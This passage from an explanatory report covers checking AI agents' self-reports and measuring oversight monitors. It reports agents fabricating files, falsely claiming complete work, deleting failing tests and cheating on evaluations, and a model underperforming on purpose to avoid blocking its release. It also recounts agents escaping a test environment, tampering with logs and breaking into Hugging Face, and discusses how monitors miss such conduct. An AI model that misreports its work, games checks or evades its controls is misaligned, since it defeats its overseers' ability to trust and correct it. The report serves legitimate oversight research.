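Some agents went further and wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as though they had downloaded it. On average, they passed off such a file as real in 22.3% of tasks where they had no download tool and 45% of tasks where the requested file did not exist. A user who checked the folder would have found a file with the right name.

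Changing the wording of the task reduced concealment in further tests on three models. Removing a required answer format, such as multiple choice, lowered the rate from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5%, and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A rigid form may leave an agent nowhere to report that it failed, so a company that needs such a form could add a field for unfinished work. Telling the three models not to guess and to report anomalies promptly also helped, but between 25% and 50% of their answers were still deceptive.

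These rates come from tasks that the researchers deliberately obstructed, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also judged all the answers. The results show that ordinary faults can trigger concealment, but not how often this happens in daily work.

### False claims about feasible work

Smyth and colleagues removed the obstacles. They asked 12 more recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers then checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had read, leniently counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared.

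The agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did it admit it. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see whether the false claims hid anything that mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

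A separate experiment compared agents that had to delegate work to subordinate agents with agents that could not. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but it did not make the agents' accounts of the unfinished work more honest. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the incomplete delegated reviews were misleading.

The study used only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Its percentages cannot be assumed to apply to short, routine tasks.

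*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions of real work that developers had made public. With the help of a language model, it identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its conduct. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had failed.

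That is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer per message, while false reports made up a growing share of them. But when Tang and colleagues analysed users of code editors and users of command-line tools separately, the growth in that share was not statistically significant in either group. The overall rise may partly reflect a change in which tools people used.

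### A measurement that depends on honest conduct

People also treat a passed test as a report that the agent solved the task as set, but an agent may pass without doing so. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

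METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as trying to improve a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and puts the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in each calculation.

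METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success and raises the estimate. METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

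The model also concealed misbehaviour in some of the incidents that OpenAI shared. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected such overt misconduct and told METR about it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

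### Training a model to confess

If ordinary training can reward false reports, one remedy is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and names any doubts or judgement calls. During training, a separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. The model isn't penalised for an admission, because the score for the original answer doesn't change.

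In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences without checking the counts. These labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. As training continued, the model's answers fooled this weak grader more often. The same grader also scored the confessions, yet the model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

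In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model may cheat on a task and then confess honestly because each is the easier way to get reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time and a false one only half the time, the honest confession has the higher expected reward.

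In tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI found an average probability of 4.4% that the model would break an instruction and then fail to confess. That is a share of all answers, including those in which the model followed its instructions. Judging a model or a monitor by this figure therefore also requires knowing how often the model broke an instruction. If it did so in half of its answers, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, but if it did so in a tenth of its answers, it failed to confess 44%.

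Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on one test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a score that would have stopped its release.

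OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore least useful for finding honest errors, which reviewers also want to catch. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions truthfully and still not mention a problem that nobody asked about. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might catch that problem.

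### Does the honesty carry over to real use?

Training models to be honest on some tasks has also made them more honest on others, which is a reason for optimism. OpenAI tested confessions on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data. In a related experiment, *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes in their answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that after this training on simple questions, the models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

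How far the model's honesty spread to other tasks depended on what it believed. In one experiment in *Spilling the Beans*, the researchers chose difficult questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, mostly with the same wrong answer. When they trained one version to affirm the correct answers and disown its usual mistakes, its honesty mostly stopped spreading to other tasks. When they instead trained it to affirm its usual mistakes, much of the spread returned. A developer who grades a model's admissions against facts it doesn't know may therefore teach it something other than honesty.

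The main objection is that the argument from ease covers only misconduct that a model can easily explain and a grader can easily verify. Suppose a model has distorted a measurement in a subtle way. If the model left this out of its report, the grader would notice 1% of the time, but the grader would misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it down 5% of the time. With equal penalties, the model scores better by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the serious one. A developer could give the grader more computing time and punish omissions more heavily, but a heavier penalty helps only if the grader finds some of the omissions.

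A model might also behave differently once it can tell that training is over. Tests cannot fully determine whether it does, because developers can score a confession only against misconduct they already know about from another source.

Related efforts have had mixed results. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI had also trained against deception, always said so when a requested file did not exist, but concealed the failed download in 72.5% of cases when it lacked a download tool. Neither study tested confessions, but both give reason to doubt that honesty on one task guarantees honesty on a similar one.

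*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is inactive while the model does its main work, so training the reporter cannot change that work, as confession training might. People still have to check its reports. An admission from any of these methods gives reviewers a specific lead, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Checking a report claim by claim

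In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's success verifiable only if someone can check it with "evidence outside the model's own narrative". A reviewer can apply that standard to a finished report in five steps.

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false. "I reviewed the files and there are no errors" contains two. List any claim that came from a subordinate agent separately, because the main agent may have passed it on without checking.
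2. For each claim, find a record that the model could not write or alter, such as a file history on a server where the agent has no right to make changes. A file that the agent created does not qualify.
3. Rerun any test or calculation that allows it, in a clean environment and from a version that the agent has not edited.
4. Sample what is left, and choose the sample at random instead of letting the agent suggest examples.
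5. Mark everything else as unverified, and keep the mark when passing the report on.

When a reviewer asks an agent whether its report is true, the answer is another self-report. It may help the reviewer decide where to look, but it counts as a further claim to check rather than as evidence.

The invented company's coding agent might finish a session on the payment software with this report: "I fixed the rounding error in refunds. All tests pass. I reviewed all 38 files that handle refunds, and there are no other errors. I did not touch the database settings. The change will not slow the service down."

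| Claim | Check | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rounding error is fixed | Rerun the refund from the customer's complaint on a clean copy | The amount is correct | Confirmed for this case |
| All tests pass | Run the tests as they stood before the session | Two of 216 fail, and the agent had deleted both | Misleading |
| The agent reviewed all 38 files | Consult the platform's own record of opened files | The agent opened 31 | False |
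| There are no other errors | An engineer reads the seven unopened files and five of the others at random | No errors found | Supported by a sample |
| The database settings are untouched | Compare them with the server's earlier copy and read the database's access log | No change and no access | Confirmed |
| The service will not slow down | None available, as the company has no load test | None | Unverified |

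The second claim shows why the starting version matters. After the deletion, all 214 remaining tests do pass, so a reviewer who reran them would only have repeated the agent's result. The session also shows that the agent saw both failures before it deleted the tests, which rules out an honest error. Even the restored tests can't prove that the code is correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

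The fourth claim gets a weaker mark because the engineer did not read everything. If three of the 31 opened files contained an error, a random sample of five would miss all three about 58% of the time. The company could ask for a larger sample where a mistake would be serious.

Nobody can do all of this by hand for 10,000 sessions a week. But a program can compare the files the agent opened with those listed in its report, and count the tests before and after each session, without any judgement from a person or a model. The company can run those two checks on every session and leave the mismatches and the samples to the engineers. Investigators found falsified transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in, so someone also has to confirm that the agent cannot edit the records that both checks depend on.

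The reviewer can then replace the agent's summary with one that a manager or regulator may rely on: "The refund in the complaint is now correct. Two tests that the agent deleted still fail. The agent opened 31 of the 38 files. An engineer read the other seven and a sample of five from the 31, and found no further errors. The database settings are unchanged. Nobody has measured the effect on speed."

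## Measuring whether a monitor works

The invented company runs 10,000 coding sessions a week and can check only a few reports by hand, so it relies on its monitor to pick out the sessions that need attention. The number of violations that reach a person in time depends on the monitor's coverage, detection rate, false-alarm rate and delay, and on the share of alerts that somebody reads. The company needs these figures separately for each kind of violation, because a monitor that catches nearly every deleted test may miss most changes to access permissions.

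### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor receives. The company estimates it by dividing the number of sessions the monitor processed by the total number that took place. The total has to come from a separate source, such as the bills for computing time, because a monitor cannot count sessions it never received.

If the bills show 10,000 sessions and the monitor processed 9,900, coverage is 99%. In one published arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the small uncovered share is mostly custom and local setups. If three of the week's five violations happened in such setups, the monitor would receive only 40% of the violations while covering 99% of the sessions. A company should therefore report coverage by type of work, including any type the monitor doesn't cover at all.

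Some sessions count as covered even though the monitor receives only part of them. Carlucci and colleagues mention a monitor that receives a model's output but not the request that prompted it. Such a monitor can detect that an agent deleted a file, but not whether the user asked for the deletion.

### Detection rate and planted cases

The detection rate is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, counting only violations in the material it checks. It is the hardest of these figures to estimate because nobody has a full list of the real violations.

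Reading random sessions that raised no alert is worthwhile because it would expose a failure that affects many sessions, but it seldom finds a rare violation. If one violation lies among about 9,900 such sessions, a team that reads 200 of them will find it about 2% of the time.

A company can also check whether the monitor had flagged violations that were discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints. If 20 were discovered this way in a year and the monitor had flagged 12 of them, its estimated detection rate is 60%. But the true rate could be lower, because violations that people notice may also be easier for a monitor to detect.

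Planted cases give a more direct estimate. These are test sessions with a known violation that the company sends through its ordinary monitoring. Someone outside the monitoring team writes them, usually by adding a violation to a copy of a real session in an environment where it can do no harm. That person keeps a register of the cases, and neither the reviewers nor the monitor's maintainers know which sessions are tests. The register records whether the monitor received each case, whether it raised an alert, whether the filters kept that alert, and when a person read the alert and acted. The company can see from these records at which step a violation would have been missed.

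Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted cases. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If it had flagged 16 of 20, the estimate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from 56% to 94%.

The choice of planted cases can change a monitor's measured detection rate more than chance does. A monitor might catch 95% of deleted tests and 40% of subtle changes to the payment rules. If 80 of the 100 planted cases are deleted tests and 20 are payment-rule changes, it will catch about 84% of them. If the real violations are 20% deleted tests and 80% payment-rule changes, it will catch 51% of them. Nobody knows the real mix, so the two separate rates are more informative than the average.

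Planted cases also contain only violations that somebody thought of. If the maintainers adjust the monitor until it catches last month's cases, rerunning those cases will show improvement even if the monitor is no better at anything else. The company needs new cases for each test, preferably from new authors, and it needs to retest the monitor when it changes the agent's model.

Developers run tests of this kind. Carlucci and colleagues describe exercises in which an agent is told to sabotage a code change so that staff can see how the monitor responds. But a test that ends at the monitor's alert doesn't measure the investigation that follows. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

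### False alarms

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags. It is easier to estimate because harmless sessions are plentiful. Reviewers judge a random sample of alerts, use it to estimate how many of the week's alerts were mistaken, and divide the result by the number of harmless sessions the monitor covered.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. When violations are rare, even a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can produce alerts that are almost all false. The invented company monitors about 9,900 harmless sessions a week, so it gets about 99 false alerts and four real ones, which means about 96% of its alerts are false.

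### Delay

Delay is the time from the violation until someone can stop the agent or undo its work. It includes the wait for the monitor to start, the monitor's running time, the wait for a reviewer, and the time the reviewer needs to decide and get permission. Carlucci and colleagues distinguish between a signal that gets stuck or lost before reaching the responsible person and an approval procedure that takes too long after that person understands the problem. The times recorded in the register of planted cases show which of these happened.

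An average delay can hide the dangerous cases. If 19 planted violations each reach a reviewer in ten minutes and one takes 17 hours over a weekend, the average is about an hour. The company should also report the longest delay and the time within which 95% of the cases reached a reviewer.

### What reaches a person

The share of alerts that people read should be calculated from all alerts, including those a filter discards before review. If a filter discards 70 of 103 alerts and reviewers read the remaining 33, they have read 32% of the alerts, even though they have cleared their queue.

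The invented company's week is an example of how the figures combine. The 10,000 sessions include five violations. Coverage is 99%, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 1%.

- The monitor flags 5 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 3.96 real violations on average.
- It also flags 9,995 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 98.95 harmless sessions.
- The team gets about 103 alerts, four of them real.

Reviewers have time to read 30 alerts, or 29% of the total, and they take them in random order. On average, about 1.2 of the five violations reach a person. A company could truthfully advertise "99% coverage and 80% detection" even though its reviewers would not see more than three-quarters of the violations.

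The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Alerts a week | Violations that reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 1.2 |
| Coverage rises to 100% | 104 | 1.2 |
| Detection rises to 100% | 104 | 1.4 |
| False alarms fall to 0.5% | 53 | 2.2 |
| Reviewers read 60 alerts | 103 | 2.3 |
| False alarms fall to 0.25% | 29 | 4.0 |
| Reviewers read every alert | 103 | 4.0 |

Perfect detection adds little because the reviewers still pick 30 alerts from a pile that is mostly false. Better coverage adds nothing on average, because it brings in real and false alerts in the same proportion. With *N* sessions, *V* violations, detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and time to read *R* alerts, the number of violations that reach a person is

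*R × Vd / (Vd + (N − V)f)*

as long as there are more alerts than the team can read. Coverage drops out of the formula. That result assumes violations are no more common in the uncovered sessions, and it fails if they cluster there, as in the example of the custom setups.

The easiest improvement may be for reviewers to read the highest-scoring alerts first instead of reading in random order. If the monitor scores each alert and all four real ones rank in the top 30, reviewers will see all four without any extra work. Detection and coverage then become the limits again. Perfect detection would raise the result from about 4.0 to 4.95, and full coverage as well would bring it to five.

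A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but its monitor will then usually miss more real violations. Suppose the change halves the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60%. If people read 30 alerts, the number of violations they see rises from about 1.2 to 1.7, but if they read every alert, it falls from about 4.0 to 3.0. The company therefore can't choose a sensible threshold until it knows how many alerts its people will read.

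A person who receives an alert may still fail to make the correct decision. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether people detect errors depends on how easy the error is to detect, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work.

### What silence proves

Suppose the monitor catches all 100 planted cases. A monitor that misses 3% of such cases would also catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At 95% confidence, the perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 3%. For larger tests, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

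| Planted cases, all caught | Miss rate that remains possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to cases like those planted. A monitor that catches 3,000 deleted tests may never have faced a falsified log.

A week of ordinary use in which reviewers find no violations proves even less. If reviewers read 30 of the 103 alerts, each of the five violations has about a 23% chance of reaching them, so they will miss all five in about 27% of such weeks. If they read every alert, they would miss all five in only about one week in 2,600.

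The second figure is too optimistic if the violations resemble each other. All five might be instances of the same behaviour, which the monitor either detects every time or always misses. If there is a 20% chance that it always misses, even a team that reads every alert will find none of the violations in about one such week in five.

If a monitor that normally raises about 99 false alarms goes a week without any alerts, it has almost certainly broken down, lost its input or had its settings changed. The company can check for this daily, for free, by setting a lower limit on the number of alerts as well as an upper one.

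### When two monitors miss the same thing

A second monitor can catch violations that the first one misses. If each monitor misses 20% of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of violations (0.2 × 0.2).

But common-cause failure, which can weaken the two-person check on face matches, affects monitors too. Suppose half of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the log that both read. Both monitors then miss the 10% of violations that fall in that gap. Each misses another 10% for reasons of its own, which is one in nine of the remaining 90%, so together they miss a further 1.1% (0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9). The joint miss rate is about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent monitors. For a miss rate *m* and a shared portion *β*, it is

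*βm + ((1 − β)m)² / (1 − βm)*

A third monitor with the same weakness would lower the joint miss rate only to about 10.1%. Adding more monitors like it could never bring the rate below 10%, so the company would do better to repair the log.

The company can measure the overlap without knowing its cause by running both monitors on the same planted cases. If each misses 40 of 200, independent monitors should share about eight misses. If they share 22, about half of each one's misses probably have a common cause, and the cases themselves may show what it is. The company should look for at least these:

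- The monitors use the same base model and so tend to misjudge the same sessions. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers also recognise a risk of collusion between a monitor and the agent it watches when both are similar models.
- They read the same log, so a missing or false entry misleads both. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors read.
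- The same person wrote the instructions for both monitors, and perhaps the planted cases too. A violation that this person never imagined gets past the monitors and the test.
- Both rely on the agent's explanation. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a human reviewer who reads it before or alongside the code tends to confirm what the agent says it intended, and that care alone doesn't prevent this.
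- One team sets the rules for everything. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues analyse, the same policies determine the agent's permissions, the alert thresholds and the requirements for code review. Pressure to work faster can loosen all three at once, although each change looks reasonable by itself.
- They share passwords or infrastructure. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a store of secrets that included credentials for its security monitoring tool, so a break-in at one service put part of the monitoring at risk.

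OpenAI now wants several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. The joint test is needed to check whether two controls are independent, because they can have separate names and separate teams without being so.

### What developers publish about their monitoring

Carlucci and colleagues, at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, compared the monitoring of coding agents with what is known about hazards in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. They applied three methods from those fields to a generic developer reconstructed from public documents. With the first, they checked whether the documents name someone for each task. With the second, they looked for controls that can fail through bad timing, such as an order to halt an agent that comes too late. With the third, they examined how ordinary variations in people's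 work can add up to a failure when no single part has broken.

The sources include figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. OpenAI counted about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity in five months, or roughly 46 a week. Anthropic samples the riskiest categories of its traffic most heavily. A second stage discards most of the alerts from the first, and people review about 30 summaries a week.

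These figures measure coverage, delay and the volume of human review, but nobody can calculate from them how many violations reach a person. A thousand escalations might include 900 real problems or nine. Anthropic's staff read about as many summaries as survive its filters, so reviewers seem to read most of what reaches them. Violations are more likely to be lost in the filters, and only running planted cases through the filters can show how often that happens.

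In long tasks, an act can also go unreviewed for much longer than 30 minutes, because the 30-minute delay starts when the interaction ends and some agents work for hours or even a day. If an agent switches off a safety check ten minutes into a six-hour session, a review 30 minutes after the session ends comes six hours and 20 minutes after the act.

Carlucci and colleagues say that the human developer's request, the agent's work and explanation, the review rules and the monitor's score should all come together in the decision to merge new code. But both companies run these monitors after the session, so the score may arrive after a reviewer has approved the change and the code is already in use. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes the score as often a warning after the fact. A company could hold each merge until the score arrives,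 though this would slow everyone down.

An agent can gradually change the standard by which people judge its work. Its code, tests and documentation become part of the company's codebase, which the agent reads before its next task and reviewers use to decide what looks normal. Carlucci and colleagues argue that if the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests that should expose it can come to share it. Planted cases built from older or independently written code would be less affected.

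Carlucci and colleagues want developers to give auditors regular figures on coverage, the time from alert to intervention, code changes per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. The public would get totals or redacted versions, because full details could reveal weak points. These metrics are only examples, but they leave out the detection rate. A company could report excellent coverage and fast intervention on every alert while its monitor missed most violations, so the figures should also include results from planted cases.

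The analysis describes the work as set out in the documents, without operating data to confirm that the problems occur. It intentionally doesn't estimate how likely or severe each hazard is. Its method for studying ordinary variation also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitor.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

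The July 2026 break-in provides the operating history that Carlucci and colleagues lacked. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. By Greenblatt's count, about 1,200 agents took part in the break-in. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks and expected to find some at Hugging Face. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

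| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs have been leaving each other messages in an internal store for software packages, and now reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scan the internal network | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the run and find the messages, but the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
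| 4–5 July | The package store fails under the agents' activity | After another alert, responders find that agents have administrator access. They take the store offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI has rebuilt the store and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
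| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Its staff had detected it earlier that week and analysed it largely with their own AI |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
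| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | It contacts Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

The alert of 27 June was correct, and it reached people who could have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in. A test that counted only alerts would count this as a success, even though the decision that followed was wrong. A planted case should therefore count as caught only if somebody takes the right action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

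Information also didn't spread beyond the people who first found it. Responders had found the messages in June, but when the store failed in July, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't realize that the messages existed or why they mattered. The repairs dealt with the compromised store and the known flaws, and evaluations restarted two days after responders discovered the compromise. Within a day of the restart, the agents had found a new route to the internet and a new way to exchange messages.

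OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about other activity, on 19 July, which involved OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that responders made the connection only when they reported the credentials they had found. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had already detected, investigated and disclosed the intrusion.

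The attack also indicates how short the delay must be for a monitor to be useful. On 11 July, within 26 minutes of first extracting confidential data from a Hugging Face server, the agents had posted working credentials where other agents could use them. They later went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level control across several in under 13 hours. An alert within an hour would have come too late to stop the sharing of credentials but could have prevented much of the rest. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents gained further access in the meantime.

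Coverage was also a problem because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. The company has since extended it to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It is also adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work.

Its goal is now to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If the teams it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. On 27 June, the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would require them to have a conclusive reason for doing so. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more, because every alert that staff can't quickly dismiss interrupts someone's work.

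OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI was assessing its own monitoring on a case whose outcome it already knew. It had also used hindsight in its retrospective reviews to get better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. The effect of an early page would still have depended on how the person who received it responded, as the events of June show.

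Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the signals of May and June. Stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim would come from planting cases that outsiders write and that differ from the July attack, then recording how long staff take to stop each one.

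## Retesting monitors as models change

Even if OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it might miss the same conduct by a newer model. A monitor's test results apply to the model it watched during the test, with that model's tools and settings. A successor may write less about its reasoning or recognise more often that it is being tested. The monitor's detection rate can then fall even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

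### What each source of evidence depends on

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, May 2026) describes which features of today's AI systems make oversight possible and how those features could disappear. The researchers interviewed 25 people from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and examined five sources of evidence about a model.

| Source | Why it is informative today | What could weaken it |
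|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Many harmful actions are obvious from the log | Harm that looks like ordinary work, and models that act differently in tests |
| Chain of thought | Models write much of their reasoning in readable text | Reasoning that stays inside the model |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | Researchers can link some patterns to human concepts | Concepts that shift during training or have no human equivalent |
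| Memory | Systems store memories and exchange messages as text | Memories in the form of number lists, or models that keep learning between sessions |
| Honesty training | It may produce honest reports that people can use as leads | Honesty that does not carry over from training to real use |

Simple probes, which search a model's activations for a chosen pattern, already run in some commercial systems. More advanced ways of reading activations are still experimental, and most honesty training is at an early stage. UK AISI finds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that newer ones could not yet replace them if they stopped working.

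Taylor and colleagues identified more than 20 ways oversight could degrade and rated them by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and a problem at the top level would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not cover AI systems far beyond human ability.

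The conclusion that oversight will probably degrade unless developers act depends more on the number of these problems than on any single one. Ten independent problems with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one. If all ten had the same cause, the chance could be as low as 20%. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how strong the case is that the problems are at least partly independent.

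The experts disagreed about whether developers will adopt latent reasoning, in which a model reasons within its internal state instead of writing text. That would remove one of the best available sources of evidence. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones, will prevent enough harm. If it won't, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is safe. Other disagreements were about whether honesty training will keep working in real use and how useful "honeypots" are, controlled scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave.

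A company can run a monitor without settling these disputes, but it has to notice when the answer changes for its own model. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors have. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it gives the considerations that produced the model's answer. Monitors need something slightly different, called monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving its user.

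Suppose the invented company's coding agent deletes two failing tests because that is the quickest way to finish. Its chain of thought reads, "These tests look outdated, so I'll remove them." The reason is false, but the monitor can still detect the deletion. In another session, the agent deletes tests again, but its chain of thought accurately describes how it fixed a rounding error and doesn't mention the deletion. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought then has no evidence of the violation.

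To detect some violations, however, a monitor has to identify the model's motive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in a test. A monitor can hardly tell from actions alone whether the model lacked the ability or chose not to use it, so it would miss the violation if the model gave a false reason in its chain of thought.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

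These results are strong evidence against treating a chain of thought as a full account of a model's reasons. They are weaker evidence against monitoring, because a model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. On a harder task, it may need to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, which gives the monitor more to read. How much a monitor can learn therefore depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning and whether it tends to do so even when it doesn't need to. A newer model may differ from its predecessor in both respects.

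More recently, UK AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models often did not reason about cheating in their chains of thought and did not reliably report it when asked. If a company uses both the chain of thought and the agent's own answers as checks, both may fail in the same session.

### The case for preserving it, and how to measure it

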